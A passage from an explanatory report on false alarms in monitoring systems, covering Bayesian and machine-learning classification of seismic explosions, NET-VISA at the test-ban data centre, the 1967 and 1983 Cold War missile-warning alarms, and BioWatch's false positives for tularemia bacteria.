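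The method also lets analysts set a cost for each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that an event was an explosion, M the cost of missing one and F the cost of a false alarm. Calling the event natural has an expected cost of p × M, and calling it an explosion has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Analysts should therefore label it an explosion when

p > F / (F + M)

O'Neill gave the same rule for accusations and responses. If missing an explosion is twice as bad as a false alarm, the decision threshold falls from 50 to 33 per cent.

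Koermer and colleagues tested the method on 155 explosions, 26 deep earthquakes and 99 shallow ones, using five discriminants, and repeated the test 250 times with different random divisions of the data. More than half of the measurements were missing, and only 25 of the 280 events had all five. The explosions included many historical nuclear tests, but the data set grouped them with conventional explosions, so the results do not show how well the method works for nuclear tests alone.

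| Method | Missed explosions | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method, complete records only | 51% | 1% | 71% |
| Bayesian, complete records only | 41% | 3% | 75% |
| Bayesian, all records | 12% | 18% | 85% |
| Bayesian, all records, missed explosions cost double | 9% | 24% | 85% |

Using all the records reduced missed explosions from 51 to 12 per cent but raised false alarms from 1 to 18 per cent. Overall accuracy still rose, because 55 per cent of the events in the data set were explosions. At these error rates, using all the records leads to fewer mistakes only if more than 30 per cent of events are explosions. If the share were 1 per cent, a missed explosion would have to be about 43 times as harmful as a false alarm to justify the change.

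This comparison is somewhat unfair to the Bayesian method, because Koermer and colleagues took P(type) from the mix of events in their data. In practice, analysts could enter a far lower probability for explosions, which would reduce false alarms but cause the method to miss more explosions.

More discriminants should help with both. On artificial data with ten discriminants, the Bayesian method missed 15 per cent of the target events, with 4 per cent false alarms, while the older method missed 69 per cent. But Koermer and colleagues generated these data from bell curves, which the Bayesian method assumes, so real data would probably be harder to classify.

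The method also assumes that gaps in the data are random, but Koermer and colleagues found signs that they are not. At an array in India, explosions with complete records differed on average from explosions as a whole in one P-wave measurement. Weak explosions are likely to leave more gaps because fewer instruments detect them, and a tester trying to avoid detection would produce weak explosions. All the test events came from the same collection as the training events, so the study did not test the method on a new region.

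### Confidence and unfamiliar events

Calibration is how closely a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. If a classifier is calibrated, 90 per cent of the events it gives a 90 per cent probability of being explosions are explosions. A classifier can be accurate overall but badly calibrated, which matters a great deal if people use its probabilities to set a decision threshold.

Training on equal numbers of earthquakes and explosions is one cause of poor calibration. Suppose such a classifier gives an event a 90 per cent probability of being an explosion, or odds of 9 to 1. If earthquakes are about ten times as common as explosions, as in the Pacific Northwest, the correct odds are a tenth of that, and the probability is a little under 50 per cent. With 10,000 earthquakes for each explosion, the probability is about 0.1 per cent. Anyone who knows the true proportions can make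 this correction.

No such formula can correct for an event unlike anything in the training data. QuakeXNet's four probabilities always add up to 100 per cent, even if the event belongs to none of the four classes, so the model may give one class a high probability because the others fit even less well.

In the test with the regional catalogue's proportions, QuakeXNet assigned a probability above 90 per cent to the wrong label for 1,652 earthquakes, more than a third of those it misclassified. If half of these wrong labels were "explosion", and every correct explosion label also had a probability above 90 per cent, about 22 per cent of its high-confidence explosion labels would be wrong. A calibrated classifier would be wrong on less than 10 per cent of such labels.

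Three senior analysts reviewed up to 50 events that were catalogued as earthquakes but that QuakeXNet had confidently classified as something else at more than two stations. They agreed that nine were explosions that the catalogue had mislabelled. Five were possibly deep volcanic earthquakes with unusually slow vibrations, a type that the training catalogue did not include as a class. The rest were earthquakes, many of them far outside the region or close to known quarries.

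The analysts also reviewed 17 catalogue explosions that QuakeXNet had confidently labelled as something else. All six agreed that five were earthquakes and only four were explosions. Several of the others resembled the same deep volcanic type. A high-confidence label that conflicts with the catalogue can therefore mean that the network is wrong, the catalogue is wrong, or the event belongs to a class the network lacks, and the probability alone does not show which.

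Koermer and colleagues included a safeguard against unfamiliar events. After their method labels an event an explosion, it rejects the label if fewer than about 5 per cent of explosions would produce such unusual measurements. When the only choices are "explosion" and "not an explosion", a rejected event becomes "not an explosion". This prevents some false alarms, but it could also dismiss a new kind of nuclear test whose measurements look unusual. The version with more categories calls a rejected event an outlier, which seems much safer because an analyst can take another look. Koermer and colleagues did not test either version on unfamiliar types of event, so they did not measure how well the safeguard works.

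### Errors that several models share

Averaging results from several stations removed two false alarms after North Korea's 2017 test, and Kharita and colleagues also recommend this approach. It works best when the stations make different mistakes. QuakeXNet misclassified 16 per cent of single earthquake recordings. The test had about three recordings per earthquake, and if errors at three stations were independent, a majority vote would be wrong only about 7 per cent of the time, but the actual error rate for whole events was 13 per cent.

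Some events had only one recording, which accounts for part of the gap. But the same classifier processed the data from each station, so anything misleading about the event could affect every result. Of the 1,652 confident errors, 288 occurred at more than two stations. Matching labels from three stations are therefore not independent evidence when they come from one classifier.

Using several classifiers does not solve this problem if they learned from the same examples. The two best networks in the Pacific Northwest study had different designs, but both confused surface events with explosions on unfamiliar data.

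Wrong labels are another common source of error. Kharita and colleagues estimated that 0.2 to 5 per cent of the earthquakes and 0.3 to 6 per cent of the explosions in the catalogue could be mislabelled. In the southern California data used by Kong and colleagues, the US Geological Survey had listed six of the scientists' own explosions as earthquakes. Classifiers learn from any such mistakes in their training data. If the test data contain them too, repeating a mistake counts as a correct answer and avoiding it counts as an error.

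Independent records can expose such errors. The scientists in southern California knew when they fired each charge, and quarry companies could supply similar logs for their blasts. Secret nuclear tests may have no such record, and one classifier may seem to confirm another when both learned from the same analysts.

### What machine learning improves

The strongest reason to use these classifiers is that they work on events too small for the comparison of Ms with mb. The explosions in the study by Kong and colleagues had magnitudes of 0.6 to 2.3, and their classifier worked with a single station up to 250 km away. To find tests at lower magnitudes, governments need methods like this and more stations near the places they monitor.

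QuakeXNet is also fast: it can process a full day of recordings from one station in about nine seconds. It could search decades of old data for events that nobody has examined, or rank new events so that analysts see the most suspicious ones first. When it is used for ranking, a wrong label could delay the review of an explosion but would not prevent it. The reviews in the Pacific Northwest also show that a classifier can help analysts find mistakes in their own catalogue.

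These methods are still mostly at the research stage. In *A Virtual Experiment to Quantify Gains in Explosion Monitoring Techniques*, US national laboratories process real and simulated events in and around the Nevada test site. They start with a system similar to those now in operation, so that they can measure how much newer methods add. This should be more informative than another accuracy figure for one classifier, because a monitoring system can also miss an explosion at the detection or event-building step.

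### How the Vienna centre uses NET-VISA

NET-VISA, the best-known machine-learning program in test-ban monitoring, identifies which signals at different stations came from the same event. It does not label events as earthquakes or explosions, but whether anyone examines an explosion can depend on its results.

NET-VISA uses a probability model of the whole network. The model includes how often events occur in each part of the world, how likely each station is to detect an event of a given size and distance, how much arrival times usually differ from predictions, and how many false detections each station produces. The program starts with a possible event suggested by one or more detections. It tries small changes to the location, time and size, and moves detections from one event to another when that improves the fit. It then calculates

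score = probability of the detections if the event occurred / probability if it did not

and drops the event if the score is below one. A station that should have detected the event but did not will lower the score. This helps to remove false events, since a group of unrelated signals will often imply an event that other stations should have recorded.

The program treats an event as more probable in places where earthquakes have occurred before. Its designers gave every location at least a small probability, because the program could never find a test in a quiet region if the probability there were zero. It still needs better evidence to detect a weak explosion in a quiet region than an equally weak earthquake on an active fault.

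*Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports that NET-VISA missed 60 per cent fewer events than Global Association, the centre's older program. In the years that Procopio and colleagues studied, analysts had to add about 13 per cent of approved events to the older program's lists. If the same improvement applied to those years, that share would fall to about 5 per cent.

NET-VISA learns its probabilities from lists that analysts have corrected. Events that the analysts overlooked are missing from these lists, so the program may underestimate how often such events occur or how well stations detect them. Kitov has found that template matching can recover many of these events from the network's recordings. NET-VISA cannot recover all of them because it works from a list of detections, which leaves out any signal that the first detector missed. The 2017 paper proposed a version that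 would avoid this limit by working directly with the recordings, but this requires a much more complicated model.

The centre has also changed how much history the program uses. NET-VISA used to update most of its seismic probabilities every week from the previous 60 days of data. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that learns from about five to ten years of data and keeps the same settings for a year or more. Its results should be more consistent, and one unusual month will have less influence, but it will adapt more slowly to distribution shifts such as a station breaking down or getting new equipment.

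In 2025 a technical working group of the treaty's member states approved this version of NET-VISA to replace Global Association as the starting point for the analysts' review, according to CTBTO (2026). Analysts will still correct the list, and the fixed screening rules still apply afterwards.

NET-VISA misses fewer events than the older program, but while the centre ran both, it added events to the automatic list that analysts had to check. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos name it as one of the two main reasons the list grew, along with the start of infrasound processing in 2016. Replacing the older program should remove some of the duplication.

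Automatic lists of infrasound events can require a lot of checking. Villarroel (2025), in *Infrasound analysis in the International Data Centre Operations*, reports that analysts have reviewed more than 117,700 automatically built infrasound events since 2010. They kept 62,700, and only 34,800 met the requirements for the published bulletin. If analysts routinely accepted whatever the software proposed, a tendency called automation bias, the 55,000 events they rejected could have stayed on the list.

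## The 1967 solar storm and the 1983 satellite alarm

Missile-warning crews have only minutes to judge an alarm, and twice during the Cold War the Sun caused a misleading signal. On 23 May 1967 solar radio noise disrupted American warning radars, and officers at first took it for Soviet jamming. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches, probably because sunlight had reflected off clouds. The two cases give only limited support to the idea that human judgement is the best protection against a false alarm, although people often cite the 1983 case as proof of it.

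### How the Sun jammed American radars

The US Ballistic Missile Early Warning System used radars in Alaska, Greenland and Yorkshire, England, to search the Arctic sky for Soviet missiles. It could give about 15 minutes' warning. A radar sends out radio pulses and picks up their echoes. The echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, so a missile twice as far away returns an echo only a sixteenth as strong. Noise at the same frequency can easily drown out the echoes. If the noise becomes 10,000 times stronger, the radar can detect the same missile at only a tenth of the distance.

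The radars worked at 440 megahertz (MHz). Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues (2016), in *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event*, found no measurement of the Sun at that frequency. But an observatory in Massachusetts recorded 373,000 solar flux units at 606 MHz, the largest burst observed until then. About 1,000 units can start to interfere with a mobile-phone base station whose antennas point at the Sun. Another instrument went off the scale at 184 MHz, so there was almost certainly strong noise at 440 MHz.

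In late May the Sun hardly sets in the far north, so it was in view of all three sites during the burst. The radar in Greenland was especially well aligned with it. Antennas pointing elsewhere probably picked up some of the noise from the side.

Officers had never seen such a burst and interpreted it as jamming, which commanders regarded as a potential act of war. All three radars used the same frequency and faced the same Sun, so their simultaneous disruption was little help in identifying the cause, although disruption at such distant sites could easily look like a coordinated attack. The air defence command, NORAD, had also declared a major upgrade of the system fully operational only eight days earlier. Radar operators in the Second World War had already mistaken solar noise for enemy jamming.

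### The bombers and the forecasters

At the peak of the Cold War, Strategic Air Command kept a third of its bombers on alert. Its exercises had four stages: crews ran to their aircraft, started the engines, taxied to the runway and, very rarely, took off. Knipp and colleagues concluded that in May 1967 the bombers stayed on the ground but were in position to leave. According to Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks*, there are no detailed accounts from individual bases, though Knipp thought some crews had gone as far as the runway.

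A launch would have been difficult to reverse. The solar flare that caused the false alarm had also disrupted the high-frequency radio that the command used to reach its aircraft. X-rays from the flare had changed the upper atmosphere on the daylight side of the Earth so that it absorbed the radio signals. According to Knipp and colleagues, crews had trained to complete their mission unless they received a clear recall.

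The natural explanation came from a small Air Force unit that worked beside NORAD's commanders inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Its forecast centre had opened in 1965 with one forecaster and one observer. By 1967 it operated around the clock and issued a main forecast and three updates a day. Observers in New Mexico photographed the flares on 23 May while the Massachusetts observatory recorded the radio bursts. Visible light and radio waves from the Sun both take about eight minutes to arrive, so a flare that appears in a telescope just as radar noise begins is good evidence that the Sun caused the noise. The forecasters had limited data but persuaded senior officers that the Sun was probably the cause, and the bombers returned to normal alert.

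The forecasters' explanation accounted for the noise but didn't rule out incoming missiles. An attacker could use a solar storm as cover, much as a nuclear tester could hide an explosion behind an earthquake. The forecasters had removed the main reason to suspect an attack, but the radars still couldn't detect missiles reliably.

The solar measurements are excellent, but the evidence about the military response is thin. Knipp and colleagues relied on the memories of co-authors who had taken part in the events or the later analysis, online tributes to the forecasters' commander after his death in 2015, and a 1995 presentation based on Air Force documents from the early 1980s. The presentation called the episode a "near incident" and mentioned "uninformed decisions" by other agencies without describing them. Several co-authors had served in the Air Force's weather service, which gained staff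 and influence after the storm. The headline of the American Geophysical Union's press release, *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war* (2016), therefore goes further than the evidence supports.

A later solar flare, on 15 July 2002, caused a NORAD radar to show several incoming objects that did not exist. The radar site confirmed that it had "painted multiple inbounds". An officer who sees noise may suspect interference, but false targets look like the objects the radar is meant to detect. In this case too, a natural explanation was available, because military forecasters had issued a warning based on the flare.

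### How Soviet satellites watched for launches

The Soviet satellite system, called Oko ("Eye"), detected the infrared light from burning rocket motors. Podvig (2002) explains in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that its sensors could pick out a missile against the blackness of space but not against the Earth's surface. The satellites therefore viewed American missile fields from the side, so that a rising missile would appear just beyond the Earth's edge. Each satellite followed a long, narrow orbit between about 600 km and 39,700 km above the Earth. A satellite had this view for only about six hours a day, so continuous coverage required at least four.

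The designers also chose the shallow viewing angle to reduce false alarms from sunlight. Light reflected by clouds or snow had to cross a long stretch of atmosphere to reach the satellite, and the air absorbed much of the infrared. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explained why this protection may have failed. On the night of the alarm, a line from the satellite Cosmos 1382 through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have pointed at the Sun. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but in this alignment high clouds could have reflected a much stronger beam towards the satellite, like mirrors, and there was less air above them to absorb it.

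American satellites looked down at the whole visible face of the Earth, so they needed other ways to remove reflections. Their sensors used infrared wavelengths that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb. This dimmed sunlight reflected from low clouds, but it also hid a missile until it reached a height of 10 to 15 km, after about a minute of flight. Each satellite scanned the Earth every ten seconds and sent to the ground any rapidly changing signal above a fixed threshold. Computers then compared successive scans, using movement as a discriminant, as seismologists use the P/S ratio. Between scans, a real missile had usually moved into another square of about one kilometre, while most natural flashes had hardly moved.

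The Soviet software could not handle reflections properly, according to Podvig. The system had entered full service only in 1982 after years of trouble, and just seven of its first 13 satellites had worked for more than 100 days.

Forden and colleagues called the cloud explanation a "guess". They considered it consistent with a Soviet decision the following year to add a geostationary satellite, which could view the missile fields from a very different direction. That is weak support, because Podvig's history shows that the Soviet Union had registered positions for such satellites in 1981, two years before the alarm, and the extra satellite also protected the system against the loss of others. But Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, cites a 1999 *Washington Post* report that an investigation had also blamed sunlight on cloud tops. Reflected sunlight remains the best explanation,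 though the exact path of the light is a reconstruction.

### What Petrov saw and why he doubted it

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the satellite control bunker south of Moscow. Most details of his decision come from interviews he gave many years later. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled a siren and a red screen with the word "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". It then reported four more launches, and its message changed to "missile strike".

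The system had never observed a real attack, so nobody could have known how often an alert rated "highest" would be right. Petrov also recalled that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks. If each of 28 independent checks let through half of all false signals, only about one in 268 million would pass them all. But a bright reflection could pass far more easily if many of the checks used the same infrared data. Petrov said the alert was so strong and clear that it made him suspicious.

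His best-known reason was the small number of missiles. He expected an American attack to be massive, and said that people "don't start it with only five missiles". He also distrusted the new system. In the BBC interview he added that operators who watched the missile fields separately had seen nothing. Podvig describes small telescopes on the satellites that gave operators a wide view of the Earth, so these operators may have been looking at pictures from the same satellite. If so, they provided a useful but only partly independent check on the computer.

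PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical Russian account, found that Petrov's interviews contradicted each other on this point. In some he said the operators' failure to see missiles had helped him decide, while in others he said the rules forbade him to use their information.

It is also unclear how much depended on Petrov. The BBC first reports that he decided not to tell his superiors, then that he called army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Forden and colleagues think the alert may already have reached the General Staff automatically, because Petrov remembered officers there calling him for more information. According to PIR Center, a main warning centre would have compared the alert with other sensors, and only the country's leaders could have ordered a launch. PIR Center overstates its case when it describes the night as routine. It relies heavily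 on a retired general who wrote that the satellites were still on trial, whereas Podvig says they entered combat service the year before the alarm. Petrov's report was probably important advice to people who still had to decide what to do.

### When the silent radars became useful

According to Physics Today, Petrov also doubted the alarm because ground radars, which he trusted more than the satellites, showed nothing unusual. But those radars could not detect a missile until it had risen above the horizon. They gave at most about 15 minutes' warning, compared with about 30 minutes from the satellites, so they should have shown nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes of a real attack.

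Petrov told one interviewer that he reported a false alarm after two minutes. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001), a later version of the article by Forden and colleagues, gives less than five minutes and describes the decision as largely a guess. At either time, the lack of radar detections was no evidence against an attack. The Soviet Union also had over-the-horizon radars, which bounced signals off the upper atmosphere and should have detected launches much earlier, but Podvig says they never played a significant role.

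The lack of radar detections became useful evidence later. Petrov told the BBC that he thought the odds of a real attack had been 50-50. If the radars would have detected 95 per cent of real attacks by the twentieth minute, empty screens at that point would have lowered the probability of an attack from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent. Petrov felt sure the alarm was false only after 23 minutes, when nothing had happened.

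Specialists resolved the 1967 alarm because they knew of a rare natural cause and had observations that pointed to it. In 1983 nobody in the bunker is known to have suggested sunlight as the cause. Petrov judged the alarm false based on how he expected the United States to start a war, and the radars could confirm this only afterwards.

### Did human judgement save the day?

In 1967 human judgement also caused the alarm, because officers interpreted radar noise as a hostile act. The forecasters could correct them because the Air Force had spent years training specialists and building observatories. A general order to be sceptical would have been a poor substitute for that preparation.

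Petrov's reasoning was sensible, but it worked partly because of how the clouds happened to be arranged. Forden points out in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that if reflected sunlight had produced hundreds of apparent launches, the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles by mistake. The cause would have been just as harmless, but an officer who judged by the number of missiles would have seen what he expected from a real attack.

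The test can also miss a real attack, because an attack might begin with very few missiles. On 25 January 1995 Russian radar crews detected one large rocket from Norway. They could have dismissed it at once by Petrov's rule, but they had a reasonable military argument for taking it seriously. Forden explains that it resembled an American missile on its way to explode high in the atmosphere and blind Russian radars before a larger strike. The rocket was actually carrying instruments to study the northern lights.

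People can also explain away a real attack. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* cites the radar operators at Pearl Harbor, who found a harmless explanation for the approaching Japanese aircraft. An enemy could encourage this mistake by suggesting a natural cause, or by creating false alarms until officers stopped reacting to them.

The many nuclear false alarms on record can't be used to measure the identification probability or how common this second error would be, because the Soviet Union and the United States never attacked each other with nuclear missiles. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would have been right every time, but would have missed any real attack.

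The famous cases are also a selected sample. Writers remember the storm and Petrov because both make good stories, and histories like these could only be written about alarms that did not end in nuclear war. Podvig (2025), in a review of Soviet accidents and false alarms, warns that the lack of a catastrophe so far does not rule one out. Petrov himself thought that most of his colleagues would have passed the alarm on, because they were professional soldiers and he had a civilian education. If he was right, what happened on his shift is poor evidence of what the average officer would have done.

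### What a second kind of sensor adds

Independent sensors have a better record in the known cases. On 9 November 1979, screens at three American command posts showed the same massive Soviet attack because someone had put a realistic training tape into the warning computer. At least ten fighters took off. Within minutes, officers checked the original data from the satellites and radars, found no missiles in either, and cancelled the alert.

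On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced another false attack warning. The displays jumped from two missiles to none and then to 200, and different command posts showed different numbers. These inconsistencies made many officers doubtful, but they checked the original sensor data before rejecting the warning. In 1995 a radar detected something real, and Forden infers that Russian satellites helped reassure President Yeltsin because they showed no launches from American missile fields.

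A second sensor is most useful when it relies on different physics from the first. Satellites detect heat from a rocket motor, while radars detect radio waves reflected from the missile or warhead. A cloud that is bright in the infrared will not normally produce radar echoes like those from a group of warheads. Suppose each system gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will give one on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If a shared cause also produces false alarms in both on one day in 100,000, joint false alarms will happen about once in 250 years. Ten out of 11 of them will come from the shared cause, so improving either sensor alone would do little to prevent them.

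Requiring confirmation from a second system also increases the chance of missing a real attack and delays the response. If each system independently detects 95 per cent of real attacks, both will detect only about 90 per cent. Waiting for the radars would have used up about half of the 30 minutes that Soviet leaders hoped to gain from their satellites. A country that plans to launch its missiles before they are hit may find that delay hard to accept, while one whose forces can survive an attack has time to wait.

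Adding sensors of the same kind helps less than adding sensors of a different kind. Soviet designers spread their satellites over several orbits partly so that sunlight would be less likely to blind all of them at once. A satellite in a different position may avoid a particular reflection, but Podvig notes that the geostationary satellites were also vulnerable to sunlight. Identical software could also make the same mistake with data from every satellite. Seismologists face this problem when they apply one classifier at several stations.

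A single solar storm could affect both satellites and radars. Radio noise from a flare reaches the radars in about eight minutes, and high-energy particles, which can damage satellites, sometimes arrive in as little as 20. The storm would most likely leave the radar unable to detect missiles, so if a satellite then reported a launch, an empty radar screen would not show that the report was false. Officers would first need to know whether the radar was working, and in 1967 they got that information from people monitoring the Sun.

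## BioWatch and natural bacteria mistaken for a biological attack

BioWatch is a network of air samplers that the US government uses to watch for biological attacks on cities. Between 2003 and 2014 its laboratories reported 149 verified matches with the DNA of dangerous bacteria, and investigators linked none of them to an attack. Unlike the false attack displays of 1979 and 1980, most of these alarms came from real organisms whose DNA fitted the tests, mainly a harmless relative of the bacterium that causes tularemia.

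### From an air filter to an alarm

In 2001 anthrax spores sent through the US mail infected 22 people and killed five. President Bush announced BioWatch in his 2003 State of the Union address, and within 80 days the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had put samplers in 20 metropolitan areas. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *DHS Should Not Pursue BioWatch Upgrades or Enhancements* (2015) that the system had about 600 samplers, mostly outdoors, in more than 30 areas and cost nearly $87 million a year.

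Each collector draws air through a filter for up to 24 hours. A worker then brings the filter to a public health laboratory. The trip can take four hours, and the laboratory needs up to eight more. A result therefore arrives 12 to 36 hours after the bacteria reach the filter.

The laboratory uses the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies chosen stretches of DNA. Heat separates the two strands, and an enzyme builds a new matching strand for each. Every cycle can double the number of copies, so 30 cycles could turn one piece of DNA into about a billion. If the sample doesn't contain the chosen stretch, PCR should copy nothing.

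BioWatch looks for five threat agents, counting two closely related ones as a single agent. The laboratory first runs one test for each agent. If a test is positive, the laboratory runs several more for other parts of that agent's DNA. If those are positive too, it declares a BioWatch Actionable Result, or BAR, even if only one collector is involved.

A BAR does not set off a response by itself. A local committee of health officials, emergency services and others decides with DHS whether there is a danger to the public. The committee can check for known threats and order more laboratory work before it joins a national conference call. Officials would request drugs from the national stockpile only after that call. A BAR still has to be explained, like an event that the Vienna centre has "not screened out".

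### Twelve years of alarms

GAO published the number of BARs for each year:

| 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19 | 4 | 9 | 31 | 16 | 20 | 23 | 14 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

*BioWatch and Public Health Surveillance* (2011), an earlier review by the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, also found that none of the dozens of BARs until then was associated with bioterrorism or human illness.

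Few of the system's samples raised an alarm. If it already had 600 collectors in 2007, each producing one filter a day, the 31 BARs that year came from about 219,000 filters, or about one per 7,000 filters. That rate is much lower than the one in 1,000 in Ericsson's earthquake example, but it still meant an alarm somewhere in the country every 12 days on average.

Nobody knows how many real attacks BioWatch would detect. DHS cannot test the system by releasing anthrax over a city, so it tested the equipment in chambers and with harmless substitutes, and used computer models for the rest. Officials told GAO that the system could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties. GAO found that DHS had never determined how sensitive the equipment must be to detect an attack of that size, so the test results could not confirm the claim. The system could also detect an attack only if one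 of the listed agents was used and passed over a sampler.

### How the tests matched the wrong bacteria

All 149 BARs came from tests for two kinds of bacteria, *Brucella* and *Francisella tularensis*, and most came from the tests for *F. tularensis*, which causes tularemia. DHS stopped testing for *Brucella* in March 2008, so all 62 BARs from 2009 to 2012 must have come from the tularemia tests.

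It is reasonable to look for *Francisella tularensis* because countries have weaponized it before and, according to CDC, as few as ten organisms can cause infection. But CDC also says that tularemia, the disease it causes, occurs naturally across most of the United States, although it is uncommon. The bacterium also has many relatives, some of which live in ticks and others freely in brackish water. One close relative, *Francisella novicida*, is abundant in the environment.

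Suppose the wind carries one of these relatives onto a filter. The laboratory extracts its DNA and uses PCR to look for a stretch chosen to identify the tularemia agent. If the relative has the same stretch, or one similar enough, PCR copies it and the screening test is positive. The verification tests target other stretches, but the relative may share those as well. More tests help only if at least one of them targets a stretch that the relative lacks. Otherwise they can all give a false positive, just as one seismic classifier can produce the same error at several stations.

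Experts told GAO that before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to find out how common these harmless relatives were. The tests came from a CDC laboratory network, and DHS was now running them every day on air samples from American cities. This was a form of distribution shift, and nobody had first measured what that air normally contained.

DHS made three changes in 2011 and 2012. In August 2011 it adopted a stricter rule for calling a PCR test positive by limiting the number of copying cycles. A sample with little matching DNA needs more cycles to produce a visible signal. Since each cycle can double the copies, lowering the limit by three cycles means a sample needs about eight times as much starting DNA to test positive. The stricter rule therefore also makes it easier to miss a small amount of a real threat agent.

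The other two changes improved the tests used to tell an attack from natural bacteria. DHS replaced the screening tests with a military set that looked for different stretches of DNA. In December 2012 it added verification tests designed to distinguish disease-causing *Francisella* from the harmless kinds. No BARs occurred in the next two years.

GAO did not analyse whether the changes had caused the drop, and noted that the yearly numbers had always varied widely without explanation. Still, no earlier year had fewer than four BARs, so two years in a row with none would be a remarkable coincidence. The zeros don't show how much the stricter rule reduced sensitivity, because a broken detector would also produce no BARs. A National Academies review in 2015 warned that no solution would be permanent, since bacteria evolve and new relatives keep appearing.

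### Were they false positives?

CDC officials and others called all 149 BARs false positives, but DHS said in its reply to GAO that BioWatch had achieved "proven operational success in the detection of airborne biological organisms" of public concern. On this view, the tests had detected what they were designed to detect, and interpreting the results was a separate task.

Whether an alarm was false depends on which question the test was supposed to answer:

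| What reached the filter | Did the DNA match? | Was the threat agent there? | Was there an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tularemia bacteria released by an attacker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tularemia bacteria from the local environment | Yes | Yes | No |
| A harmless relative with similar DNA | Yes | No | No |

DHS had a point about the laboratories. A positive caused by a contaminated sample would mean that staff had made a mistake, but a natural bacterium can cause a positive even when the laboratory work is perfect. The two problems need different fixes, and calling both "false positives" hides that. DHS's defence also works well for the middle row of the table, because a positive test for tularemia is correct if a wild tularemia bacterium has landed on the filter.

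It works badly for the bottom row, where most of the alarms seem to belong. The tests were supposed to detect the tularemia agent, but they came back positive when only a relative was present. GAO defines a false positive as a reading that indicates an agent that is not there, so by that definition these alarms were false even as detections of the agent. The critics are also right that the government built BioWatch to warn of attacks. Knowing that the chemistry was sound does not help a health official decide whether to close an airport.

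Better tests could eliminate the errors in the bottom row. But if the attacker uses an ordinary natural strain, no DNA test for tularemia can distinguish the top row from the middle one, because the same DNA is on the filter in both cases. Seismologists had a similar problem at Lop Nor, where even proof of an explosion would not have shown that it was nuclear.

### What could show that someone had released it

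For a few agents, a detection alone would be strong evidence. The smallpox virus no longer exists in the wild, so a confirmed match on a city filter would point to a release or a laboratory accident. A match for tularemia bacteria is much weaker evidence because they live in most of the country, especially since attacks almost never happen.

Other evidence can help distinguish an attack from a natural event. Laboratories can try to grow the organism, which shows whether it is alive and whether antibiotics will kill it. PCR cannot show this because it also copies DNA from dead cells. Positives at several neighbouring collectors downwind of one point would fit a release better than a single positive, although a dust storm might produce a similar pattern. CDC lists signs among patients that suggest bioterrorism, including an unusual number or type of cases, and disease in people who neither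 live in nor have travelled to areas where it normally occurs.

The signs among patients are probably the most convincing, but they appear only once people are ill, and BioWatch is meant to warn before that happens. A committee that waits for sick people will rarely treat a natural bacterium as an attack, but it will lose much of the time the samplers were meant to gain.

### How local officials responded

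The alarms exasperated state and local officials, according to HSToday, a trade publication on homeland security. These officials would bear much of the blame for a mistaken response, which could close airports and shopping centres, waste stockpiled medicine and give healthy people drugs with harmful side effects. At a 2009 workshop, public health officials largely agreed that they would lose their credibility if they took drastic action in error.

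Some officials added checks of their own. One told a National Academies workshop that he took an extra hour to assess a BAR before any national call. This was sensible, since every previous alarm had been harmless and an hour is short compared with the 36 that a result can take. But officials who have correctly dismissed many alarms may be slower to believe a real one. BioWatch's record cannot show whether this happened, because no real alarm is known to have occurred.

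Officials were also unsure how to respond to different kinds of detection. GAO reviewed summaries of DHS training exercises and found that in many local areas, in some cases more than half, officials still wanted more guidance.

An opinion article in The Hill reports that in Seattle, BioWatch committees were the only setting where public health and public safety leaders met regularly, and credits that group with the first detection of COVID-19 in the United States. BioWatch did not test for coronaviruses, so the detection supports the value of the meetings more than that of the air samplers.

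### The attempt to automate the alarm

DHS had wanted a faster system from the beginning. Its planned replacement, Generation 3, was a "lab in a box" that would sample the air, run the PCR tests and send the result to officials without anyone handling a filter. It would analyse the air every four to six hours.

The machines were unreliable. An automated system crashed repeatedly during a trial in New York in 2008. DHS tested two candidates for Generation 3 in 2010 and 2011, and one dropped out after failing to meet a requirement. Detectors also malfunctioned in the field, and testers blamed exhaust from a nearby motorway and metal dust from train brakes.

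More frequent testing would also have produced more false alarms. At the 2007 rate per test, running six to eight automated tests a day instead of one would raise false alarms from 31 a year to between 190 and 250. The real increase might be smaller, because a shorter sampling period collects less DNA, but local officials expected false positives to become a bigger problem. They also said they would need complete confidence in a machine that reported results without a person interpreting them.

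The benefit of faster detection was also uncertain. GAO cited a model of an anthrax attack in which more people died when detection took two days and distributing medicine took ten than when detection took five days and distribution took two. A city that cut its distribution staff to fund faster detection could therefore have more deaths in an attack.

An earlier GAO review had found that DHS never properly justified its need for the new system, Generation 3. According to the Los Angeles Times (2012), none of the officials interviewed could describe how the department had decided that the system was justified. DHS then commissioned a comparison with the alternatives, concluded that the advantages of automation did not justify the cost, and cancelled the purchase in April 2014. DHS estimated that an automated system would cost about $96 million a year to run, excluding the price of the machines.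 GAO calculated from the department's data that daily manual collection cost about $85 million a year. The automated system would be cheaper to run only when compared with a manual system with three collections a day, at $205 million.

### BioWatch in 2025 and 2026

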